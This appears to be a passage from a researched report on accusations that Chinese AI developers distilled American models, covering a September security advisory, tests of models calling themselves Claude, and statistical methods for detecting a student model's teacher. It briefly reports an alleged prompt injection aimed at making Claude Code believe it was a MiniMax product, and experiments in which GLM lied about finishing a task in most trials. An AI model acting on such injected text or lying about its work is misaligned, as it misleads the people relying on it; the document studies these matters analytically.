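The spokesperson also made Xian's argument about the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said that Chinese models already lead the world in some areas. K3's results in front-end coding support the second point. They would be strong evidence against an accusation that K3 merely imitates Fable, since a student model that only copies Fable should not beat it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that distillation was one part of K3's training, because a developer can combine answers from several teacher models and then improve the student through reinforcement learning.

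The ministry accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, has done so, using Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, and Kratsios had already accepted that some distillation is legitimate. The comparison is also no response to the complaint about false accounts.

China also threatened to respond if the United States acted on the accusations. In July the ministry promised to take "all measures necessary", and in September Tom's Hardware reported a further warning of "countermeasures".

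### The September advisory

The government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA handles electronic intelligence for the US, and CISA protects civilian government networks and infrastructure from cyberattack. The agencies accused six named companies of extracting "billions of tokens" over "millions" of requests since at least late 2024. The table gives the agencies' main claims. Its entry for Z.AI (Zhipu) comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

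| Company | Alleged period | Some of the American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, GPT-5, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
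| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning |

The agencies repeated the K3 charge, saying that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data to train the model. They gave no amount or date, so the September version is no easier to check than Kratsios's post.

The DeepSeek entry can be checked against the models' release dates, which are all public. DeepSeek released several versions under the V3 name and two under the R1 name. The next table lists them by release date, together with the American models on the agencies' list.

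| Date | American model on the list | DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 24 March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1-0528 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
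| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are missing from the table because they came out before 2025. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never released models under those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

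The January 2025 version of R1 cannot have learned from most of the models on this list, because only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a "mini" model were available before it. People were already testing it that month, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", so readers would naturally assume they mean that version.

Counting DeepSeek's later versions removes part of the problem. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews to train R1-0528, and Grok 4 to train V3.1. It could also have used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for V3.1 if it worked very quickly, and it had more time to use them for V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so DeepSeek could have used it only for the final V3.2 in December. If "V3" means everything up to V3.2, then DeepSeek could have used each model on the list to train at least one version.

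But that reading contradicts the agencies' dates. They said DeepSeek distilled these models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until August and September 2025. Even if "mid-2025" extends to the end of August, Sonnet 4.5 came out too late. The statement as written is therefore wrong about the period or the list of models.

The Moonshot list may explain the mistake. Of its eighteen models, all but Fable 5 were out by October 2025. It includes none from the eight months before Fable, even though Anthropic and OpenAI released several stronger models in that time. The newest model on DeepSeek's list is from the end of September 2025. Both lists look as if someone compiled them from evidence gathered around autumn 2025 and later added Fable to Moonshot's. If so, the agencies may have correctly identified the models DeepSeek used but been careless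 about when it used them.

MiniMax's entry has a smaller problem of the same kind. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could only have contributed to a later version such as M2.1. M2.1 came out in December, which fits the period the agencies gave.

### An open-weight model on the list

The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone build on it. Moonshot therefore needed no false accounts or proxy services to use it, yet the agencies included it in an account of "malicious" distillation of "restricted proprietary functionalities". Either they overlooked that the model was open-weight, or the list covers every American model they believe Moonshot used, whether or not its owner objected.

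The entry also leaves the agencies' sources unclear. If Moonshot ran GPT-oss-20b on its own machines, OpenAI would have no record of it. The agencies could have learned of Moonshot's use of the model from a company that hosts it for customers, from a routing service's logs or from something Moonshot published. They could also have seen inside Moonshot's systems. Kratsios's description of an internal distillation platform is some evidence that they did, since a request reaching Anthropic would not normally show how Moonshot's software chose its route. But the government might have learned about the platform from Anthropic, which has said that some Chinese developers used Claude to write their distillation software.

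Other entries on Moonshot's list look like unchecked notes. "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" appear separately, although the second is Google's nickname for the first. The model generates images, so it would be an odd source for the software engineering and maths skills that the agencies say Moonshot wanted. The list also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so the entry may refer to one of the GPT-3.5 models that replaced them.

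If the names came from configuration files or a reseller's menu, that would explain the duplicates and imprecise labels. It would also weaken the accusation, because a model's name in either place shows only that a developer could send requests to the model, or did, and not that the developer trained on the answers.

### Published evidence and unsupported claims

The agencies gave no source for their lists of models. The only footnote in the passages about DeepSeek and Moonshot is to DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The agencies cite it to argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek wrote there that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies did not estimate the missing cost.

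Much of the rest of the advisory is advice for American AI companies. Help Net Security lists the warning signs: accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. These signs help a provider find suspicious customers, but a reader can't use them to check the accusation against any particular company. The agencies also suggest that companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, or move those users to weaker models.

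Some details are specific enough to suggest that the agencies had seen real records. The agencies say that MiniMax used prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text given to a model) to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. They also named StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused in February or June, so they were probably not relying on those disclosures alone. The government may hold classified evidence, such as intercepted messages or reports from insiders, but it hasn't said so, and it would have good reason to protect those sources.

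Two of the agencies' broader conclusions go further than the evidence they published. The agencies say the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development work. Scale can't establish that, because a few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of the text used to pretrain a model like Inkling, and even a large volume of borrowed text might add little to what a developer could have produced itself. The agencies' conclusion also conflicts with Toner's testimony to the Senate and fits badly with Kratsios's own claim about the GB300 chips, in which he describes a company investing heavily in training.

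The agencies also say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed or supported them. The US intelligence community's standards define "likely" as a 55 to 80% chance, so if the agencies used the word in that sense, they left considerable room for doubt.

### SCSP's October report

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its own study in October. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online companion to the study, attributes at least 44.8 million Claude exchanges to four Chinese companies. SCSP got that total by adding Anthropic's February and June figures, so it doesn't confirm them. The companion describes the figures as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. That caution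 is notable because SCSP favours strong measures to preserve the American lead in AI.

According to SCSP, Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba covered 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic's September total implies at least 122 million more exchanges in the eight weeks from then to the end of July. Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day, which is high but below the busiest day Anthropic reported, so the two totals are compatible.

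SCSP found documented use of DeepSeek and Qwen by the Chinese government, but only indirect government ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Government offices can use a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

SCSP also compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", and the timing supports that warning. Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, while the security agencies date the campaigns from "at least" late 2024 and place most of the activity they describe after R1's release. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but nobody has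 published evidence of a campaign large enough to explain the narrowing in 2023 and 2024.

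## What does it prove when a model says it is Claude or ChatGPT?

The easiest way to look for evidence that a model was trained on another model's outputs is to ask it its name. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described this as "a signal that the model was trained on data from Anthropic". Kimi K3 also sometimes called itself Claude in July, just before the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

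When someone asks a language model who it is, it produces a likely continuation based on its training and on the system prompt, the instructions the host places before a conversation. It can't look up its own name. Developers usually teach the model the right name in post-training, using invented conversations in which a user asks who built it. Careful testers leave the system prompt empty and avoid hosts that add their own.

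### Kimi K3's answers in July

On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, a group of researchers asked it directly who it was. In ten answers, it called itself Kimi six times and Claude four times. With so few answers, the result is compatible with K3 calling itself Claude anywhere from about 17% to 69% of the time. A user quoted in *On Kimi K3* put the rate at one in ten.

The researchers repeated the test on 20 July. K3 now gave its own name every time they asked the direct question, and it didn't claim to be Claude in any of 40 answers across four set-ups. Even if K3 still claimed to be Claude only 10% of the time, there would be about a 1.5% chance of getting 40 answers without that claim, so the host had probably fixed the problem. It could have changed the system prompt or adjusted the model. Either way, almost all of K3's training data was the same on both days.

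Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a larger test at about the same time. K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, while comparison models from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI never did in 48 answers each. All these developers train on web pages that mention Claude, so if such pages were enough to cause the mistake, the other models should have made it too.

If the answers were independent, a gap of seven to nothing would arise by chance about once in 80 tries. But most of K3's Claude answers came from one phrasing of the question. Greenblatt's result is therefore better evidence that one wording tends to make K3 answer "Claude" than that K3 calls itself Claude 15% of the time. The result also helps explain why testers who used different questions got such different rates.

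Qwen is also an awkward comparison because Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train recent versions of it. If Anthropic is right and Greenblatt tested one of those versions, Qwen's results show that a developer can train a model on Claude's reasoning without the model calling itself Claude.

### The dated version names

Greenblatt's other finding is harder to explain away. When he wrote the first words of K3's reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling, K3 identified itself by names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. That name, which ends in a date, is Anthropic's technical name for Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers put it in their requests to choose that model.

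Claude models themselves didn't give their own dated names in these tests. They tend to name older versions, probably because most of the text about Claude in their training data predates them. In the Google developer forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user reported that Opus 4.5 called itself Sonnet 4 and sometimes Sonnet 3.5. A student model that only copied Claude's answers to "who are you?" should therefore have picked up the older names.

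K3 must have learned the dated names from some other kind of text, and software logs are an obvious candidate. The programmer yurukusa has published a short program for reading Claude Code's logs, in which every reply is labelled with the exact name of the model that wrote it. If a developer collected or bought such logs and trained on them without removing the labels, its model would learn to associate Claude's replies with those names. K3 reportedly gave dated names only for Claude models, although public code is full of the equivalent names for OpenAI's models.

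Anthropic's dated names also have innocent sources, since they appear in public code and people post them in ordinary conversation. According to another message in the same forum thread, Claude gave both its own dated name and the one for Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's website, probably because both were in the site's system prompt. K3's training text reportedly runs to early 2026, late enough to include such posts. The prefilled words matter too, because an opening that already pointed to Claude could lead any model that had seen enough code to produce a Claude name.

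So the dated names make it more likely that Moonshot trained on harvested logs, but they don't prove it. They are also weak evidence for the government's specific accusation. Logs naming Opus 4.5 would support a charge that Moonshot trained on older Claude models rather than on Fable, which came out seven months after Opus 4.5.

If Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the answer "I'm Claude" may sometimes be true. It would then be evidence that Moonshot had access to Claude, but not evidence of how K3 was trained. Forwarding wouldn't explain the dated names, though, because Claude doesn't normally call itself by them.

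### How often other models get their names wrong

After Anthropic's first accusations in February, a researcher gave 102 models 32 short prompts in English and Chinese, repeating some prompts to get 56 answers per model. Thirty-eight models said at least once that they were another company's model. The highest rates of such answers were 77% for a version of DeepSeek V3.2 and 39% for Kimi K2.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

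A later survey tested 190 models in eight languages. About 60% of them gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. A single screenshot of a wrong name is therefore very weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when a model often gives a wrong name and the name is consistently the same. When three Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, that name was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones, which suggests that its developer never taught it a name.

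ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has more recent results, from November 2026, covering 48 models, ten languages and 50,700 answers. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Developer | Named its own developer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.5 preview | Meituan | 9.8% | Anthropic, 41.2% |
| Hy3 preview | Tencent | 32.2% | Anthropic, 29.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 8.4% | OpenAI, 77.1% |
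| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96.6% | OpenAI, 2.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 94.3% | Anthropic, 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 95.5% | DeepSeek, 2.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 100% | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 100% | none |

These results match the published accusations poorly. The two models that most often claim to be Anthropic's come from Meituan and Tencent, which neither Anthropic nor the US security agencies have named. Alibaba and Moonshot, to which Anthropic attributes the most exchanges, have perfect scores. Meituan and Tencent may have distilled Claude without anyone noticing. But Meituan's LongCat also named more than 40 other organisations, including Ford and Zoom, so it may have had little training in who made it.

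How a model identifies itself can depend heavily on the language of the question. Tencent's model named its developer in 98.2% of answers in simplified Chinese but only 0.9% in French. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in every English answer but only 67.3% of those in simplified Chinese. In May, users noticed that Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen in Chinese, and one commentator claimed that Anthropic had distilled Alibaba's model, according to the coding-tool company Kilo. Some users suspected that dishonest resellers were substituting a cheaper model, but another user got the same answer through Anthropic's own programming interface. Kilo thought contamination and the wording of the prompts were more likely causes than distillation. The same explanations should also be considered for Kimi.

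### Learning a name from text that doesn't contain it

People who doubt that Moonshot distilled Claude often point out that a competent developer would have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data before training. In July 2026, researchers ran an experiment relevant to this objection. They took 1,000 everyday requests with human-written answers from a public dataset, leaving out the part in which chatbots play characters. They then collected new answers to the same requests from six AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and filtered out every request or answer that mentioned an AI model, a company or anything else about the answerer's identity.

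The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same student on each set of answers, training only a small number of added weights. The copy trained on people's answers was the control, to show how much a student's claims about itself change when it merely learns to answer questions. The researchers asked each copy 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and had another model classify each copy's 176 answers.

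Their main example was OLMo-3-32B, an open-weight base model whose training data is also public.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers claiming to be GPT | Answers claiming to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People's answers | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 70.5% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answers | not stated | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's answers | not stated | 54.0% |

A student model fine-tuned on 1,000 of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, none of which mentioned Claude, claimed to be Claude in 93 of 176 answers. The control, fine-tuned only on text written by people, did so in five. The control also claimed to be GPT in 45.5% of its answers, so a student can often call itself GPT without being fine-tuned on any model's output.

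The likely explanation is that the student learned in pretraining to associate the name Claude with a certain writing style, much as it learned to associate Shakespeare's name with his. Web pages contain many conversations with chatbots, often labelled with the chatbot's name. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers makes the student write in Claude's style, which makes "Claude" the most likely answer when somebody asks its name.

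Several of the results fit this explanation. After training on GPT-4o's answers, eight of nine base models claimed to be GPT more often. The exception was Pythia, an old model with very little chatbot text in its training data. The effect was generally larger in models with more recent training data. OLMo-3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, and training OLMo-3 on DeepSeek-V3's answers had little effect on what it called itself. Models also tended to name an older, better-known version than the one whose answers they were trained on. Qwen3.5-397B, trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

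Given this last pattern, if Kimi K3 had only absorbed Claude's style, it should mostly have named a well-known older version. K3 used the dated name for Opus 4.5, which suggests that it also learned from text containing that name.

To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English without formatting. A list of territories became "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro. Brazil have many cities." They tested the rewritten answers on the three student models most affected by the originals, all of which had already been through post-training. In two of the three, the rewriting removed nearly all the effect. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the original answers had raised the rate at which the model claimed to be Claude by 66 percentage points over the control, and the rewritten ones still raised it by 28. Something in the answers'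 content or organisation must have survived the rewriting.

The experiment weakens the argument that a competent distiller would have left no trace, because the student adopted the teacher's name even after that name was deleted. But it doesn't show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers itself, since training on a public dataset of them would have the same effect.

It is also hard to generalise from OLMo to finished products, because results varied widely among ten models that had already been through post-training. Nvidia's Nemotron models barely changed, and Inkling took on a teacher's name only after training on Gemini's answers. Only some Chinese models shifted strongly towards Claude or Gemini, perhaps because they had seen similar text before. But two base models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, shifted much more than their finished versions, so the differences may only reflect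 how thoroughly each developer had taught its model a name. The researchers ran each set-up once and say they are unsure whether the method can detect distillation.

### How much of Claude comes with the name?

The researchers also tested whether a student model that claims to be Claude also expresses Claude's opinions. They used Qwen3.5-397B, which claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers before fine-tuning, 4.0% after fine-tuning on answers written by people, and 40.3% after fine-tuning on Claude's answers. They asked it 20 politically sensitive questions about China, five times each. The version trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested". The training answers dealt with everyday matters, so they contained little that would change Qwen's answers on politics. Training on millions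 of exchanges might transfer more of Claude's opinions.

The researchers who had questioned K3 on 17 July reasoned that a model trained on a large amount of Claude's text might have learned Claude as a separate character, which the right instruction could bring out. To test this, they added one line to the system prompt telling the model that it was Claude or some other AI, and measured how its behaviour changed. They tested seven models but concentrated on K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, because users had reported both calling themselves Claude.

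With an empty system prompt, GLM named itself correctly in all ten answers. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, the share of sensitive questions about China that it answered without censorship rose from 17% to 85%. They also gave it situations that rewarded a lie. In one, a hiring manager asks whether it has finished summarising a document, after promising to hire only candidates who say yes. GLM lied in 63 to 69% of these tests by default, and in 22% when told it was Claude.

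The control prompts are evidence against the first impression that GLM contains a copy of Claude. Telling GLM that it was ChatGPT, a helpful assistant, or even GLM lowered its rate of lying to between 20 and 40%, and a system prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%. GLM also censored less when the prompt placed its developer in the West without telling it that it was Claude. Most of the change therefore came from telling GLM that it was an assistant at work, or that its maker was Western.

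The wording of the answers was more specific to Claude. The researchers counted how many of each model's replies to the same situations contained certain phrases and punctuation, and the table gives the shares.

| Model | An opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | An em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
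| GLM | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| K3 | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| K3 as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When GLM answered as Claude, it moved closer to Sonnet 4.6 on the first two measures and further from it on the others. It was imitating a stereotype of Claude, which it could have learned from Claude's outputs or from web pages that quote them. The researchers chose these markers by hand, and older Claude models may have used "I appreciate" more often than Sonnet 4.6 does.

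K3 hardly changed. When told it was Claude, it accepted this only five times in ten, though it had called itself Claude four times in ten without any instruction. Its style stayed the same, and it almost never lied under either name. It rarely used Claude's characteristic openings, and its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's, which suggests that it didn't stay the same simply because it was already so much like Claude. Its honesty isn't evidence of a particular likeness to Claude either, since GPT-5.2 was just as honest in these tests.

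If K3 did learn from Claude, Claude's text has probably blended with everything else in its training. Greenblatt found that K3 describes its values in Claude-like terms, but that its hidden reasoning looks more like that of OpenAI's models. *On Kimi K3* quotes another researcher, Jan Betley, who found that K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability that the AI boom would collapse when the question was about investing in Anthropic. This subtler resemblance goes beyond using Claude's name, but a model that identifies as Claude might favour Anthropic for that reason alone.

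### Which link the name supports

A model's name for itself is evidence about use, one of the four links in the accusers' claim, because it can show that text by or about a particular teacher reached the student's training data. It can't show who collected the text or whether they broke any rules to get it. It also doesn't measure how much the text affected the student's ability. OLMo learned to call itself Claude from 1,000 answers to everyday questions, far too few to have made it a strong programmer.

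The names models give also don't reliably show which teacher models a developer used. Early open-weight models often called themselves ChatGPT, so developers have a particular reason to train that answer out. Greenblatt found that K3's hidden reasoning mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a maker it should avoid claiming. K3 may call itself Claude rather than ChatGPT partly because Moonshot worked harder to suppress the name ChatGPT.

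For the same reason, a correct answer doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on another company's model. Anthropic says Qwen 3.7 learned from Claude, but Qwen3.7 Max named its own developer every time in ZenMux's tests. A developer can teach a model its name with a small set of invented conversations, without affecting its other abilities. A model whose developer used Claude only for grading or cleaning data may never have learned to call itself Claude.

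Open weights help a little, because someone who runs K3 on their own machines can leave out the host's system prompt and be sure that no one is forwarding the questions to Claude. But running the model locally doesn't undo any identity training that Moonshot did before publishing the weights.

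## Can statistical tests on a model's answers reveal its teacher?

A developer can easily train a model to give the right name, but hiding a teacher's influence on everything else the model writes is harder. Training on a teacher's answers makes the student assign a higher probability to similar text, and since 2025 several research groups have built statistical tests on this effect. Unlike watermarking, these tests need no preparation by the teacher's owner.

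Each test compares two hypotheses about a suspect model and a particular teacher, $T$. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that the suspect is independent, meaning it learned nothing from $T$'s outputs. The alternative, $H_1$, is that it did learn from them. An auditor computes a score for how much the suspect resembles $T$, and rejects $H_0$ if the score is higher than an independent model would plausibly get. The hard part is knowing what independent models score, because they learn from much of the same web text as $T$ and often solve problems in the same way.

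### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared the suspect model with an earlier version of itself, which they call the reference. The two versions share much of their training, so if the newer one is much better at predicting a particular teacher's answers, its recent training is the likely reason.

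The auditor sends the same questions, about 200 of them, to every candidate teacher and collects the answers. For each answer, the auditor computes the average loss per token under the suspect, $\ell_S$, and under the reference, $\ell_R$. A lower loss means that the model finds the answer more probable. The score for teacher $k$ is the average improvement over its $N$ answers:

$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)})\Big)$$

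Here $x_i$ is a question and $y_i^{(k)}$ is teacher $k$'s answer to it. The auditor needs only text from the teachers but needs probabilities from the suspect and the reference, which anyone can compute if both models' weights are downloadable.

Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 1.1 on Claude's answers and 0.6 on GPT's, and the newer version has losses of 0.7 and 0.5. Claude is the more likely teacher because the loss fell by 0.4 on Claude's answers and by only 0.1 on GPT's, even though the newer version still predicts GPT's answers better.

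To check the method, the researchers trained each of several small models on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that the training improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Without the reference, the suspects' raw probabilities pointed to the right teacher for only two of the 19. In one series of tests, the method worked after the student had trained on 32 examples. It also picked the right teacher, out of ten candidates, for seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1.

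In all these tests, the real teacher was among the candidates. An auditor investigating an accused model can't be sure of that, and one candidate will always come first even if none is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a second test based on the margin between the best and second-best scores. They call a model distilled only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions and the same candidate comes first on both.

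The threshold has to be set using models whose teachers are known, and the results depend heavily on the models chosen. When the researchers used other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students. It produced no false positives when they removed the real teacher from the candidates. The six students it missed were all trained on a Llama model that doesn't write out long reasoning. When the researchers set the threshold using students of different teachers, the test picked the wrong teacher for five of the 19. An auditor who wants to know whether a model learned from Claude would therefore first need some confirmed students of Claude.

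Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem. When the researchers left out R1's reasoning traces and kept only its final answers, the method picked the wrong teacher for every one of R1's students. Those students had learned from long reasoning, so they had improved more on other models' reasoning than on R1's short answers. If the teacher were a closed model that shows outsiders only summaries of its reasoning, the test would likewise tend to miss it and instead identify an open-weight model that shows its reasoning in full. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' complete traces, so they could run a much better test than an outsider could.

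### Turning a score into a p-value

A p-value is the chance that an independent model would score at least as high as the suspect did. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) estimated it by training their own independent models, which auditors call shadow models.

From the closed-model company's logs, the auditor takes questions that the suspect's developer sent to the teacher, along with the teacher's reasoning for each one. Chen and Du used 500 questions. They fine-tuned 50 copies of the suspect's base model on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers produced without the teacher. They trained each copy on a random half of the questions.

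The auditor then measures how probable each model finds the teacher's reasoning. For question $i$, call the suspect's average log-probability per token $g_i$. The 50 distilled shadows give 50 values for the same question, which the auditor summarises as a bell curve, and the independent shadows give a second curve. The evidence from the question is the log of the ratio between the heights of the two curves at $g_i$, and the total over all the questions is the suspect's score:

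$$\lambda_i = \log\frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{500}\lambda_i$$

One question is very weak evidence. If an auditor compared a distilled model with an independent one on a single question, the distilled model would score higher only about 67% of the time. Over 500 questions the small differences add up, and in the study the two groups' scores didn't overlap.

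The last step is to rank the suspect against the $M$ independent shadows:

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of independent shadows scoring at least as high as the suspect})}{M+1}$$

If the suspect is independent, and its developer trained it in the same way as the auditor trained the 50 independent shadows, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 51 models. Its chance of coming first is 1 in 51, or just under 0.02. A suspect that ranks above all 50 shadows gets exactly that p-value, and a more extreme score can't lower it. The auditor can lower this limit only by training more shadows. The first four rows below are from Chen and Du, and the last two follow from the formula.

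| Independent shadow models | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.020 |
| 99 | 0.010 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

At a significance level of 0.02, where the auditor accuses a model only if its p-value is below 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones. However, the study used only one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and its main suspects were small, with 3 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

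The p-value is valid only if the independent shadows are a fair sample of what an innocent developer might have built. Chen and Du's independent shadows learned from reference answers. An innocent developer might instead have trained on another AI model's reasoning, which could resemble the teacher's more closely than the reference answers do. Such a model might outscore every independent shadow without having learned anything from the teacher, a case the study didn't test.

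The method also depends on the company having attributed the logged accounts to the right developer. If it hasn't, the auditor will be testing the suspected model on questions its developer never asked. But a positive result on correctly attributed logs would be unusually valuable, because it would connect particular exchanges to a particular model. To run the test on K3, an auditor would need a copy of the model from before the alleged training and would have to fine-tune it 100 times.

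### How many false accusations to expect

Suppose an auditor tests ten models against five possible teachers, which makes 50 pairs, and none of the ten learned from any of the five. With a false-positive rate of 0.02, the auditor should expect $50 \times 0.02 = 1$ false accusation. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the auditor could divide 0.05 by the number of pairs and accept only p-values of 0.001 or less. That would take at least 999 independent shadows of each suspect, which is feasible for models of a few billion weights but would be extremely expensive for a model the size of K3.

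A p-value of 0.02 also doesn't mean that the accused model has a 2% chance of being innocent. Suppose that five of the 50 pairs are real cases of distillation and the test catches all five. At a threshold of 0.02, the other 45 will produce 0.9 false accusations on average, so about 15% of accusations will be false. The share would be lower if the auditor tested only pairs with other evidence of distillation, such as logs that link a developer's staff to the teacher. The test is therefore much better for checking a specific accusation than for searching through every model on the market.

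### Expert routing

Many large models, including DeepSeek-R1, are mixtures of experts. Each expert is a small part of the network, and a router chooses which experts process each token. R1's router picks eight of 256. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, proposed that a student inherits its teacher's routing habits along with its answers.

The researchers measured how often each expert in a model's last expert layer handles each subject (specialisation) and how often two experts work on the same token (collaboration). Because the experts are numbered arbitrarily, the researchers first matched the two models' experts to make these profiles as similar as possible, then measured the remaining distance between them. A small distance suggests that one model learned from the other.

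Outsiders can't see the routing of a closed model, and some models have no experts. In either case, the researchers fine-tune a proxy, the open mixture-of-experts model Moonlight-16B, to imitate the original model's answers to 280 prompts. They then measure the proxy's routing.

To test the method, they trained a pair of students on each of nine datasets covering code, maths, science and puzzles. Only one student in each pair learned from R1's outputs, and the task was to identify it. Using a proxy for R1 and the students' actual routing, the researchers got eight of the nine pairs right, which they report as 94% accuracy because they averaged over four subject groups of different sizes. With proxies for both teacher and students, they got all nine right. Guessing would get eight or more right about 2% of the time, so the method is probably detecting something real. But a classifier that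 used only writing style got seven of the same nine pairs right, so routing did better by only one or two pairs.

Surprisingly, the method did better when it used proxies for the students instead of their real routing. A proxy learns only from the original model's text, so it can't reveal anything about that model's routing that the text doesn't already show. The distance between two proxies is probably an indirect measure of how similar the two models' texts are.

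The method is of little use against a single accused model. In the experiment, exactly one student in every pair had learned from R1, so the researchers only had to pick the one with the smaller distance. An investigator with one suspect would need to know how small a distance counts as evidence, but the study doesn't give a threshold or a false-positive rate for that case.

### What can mislead the tests

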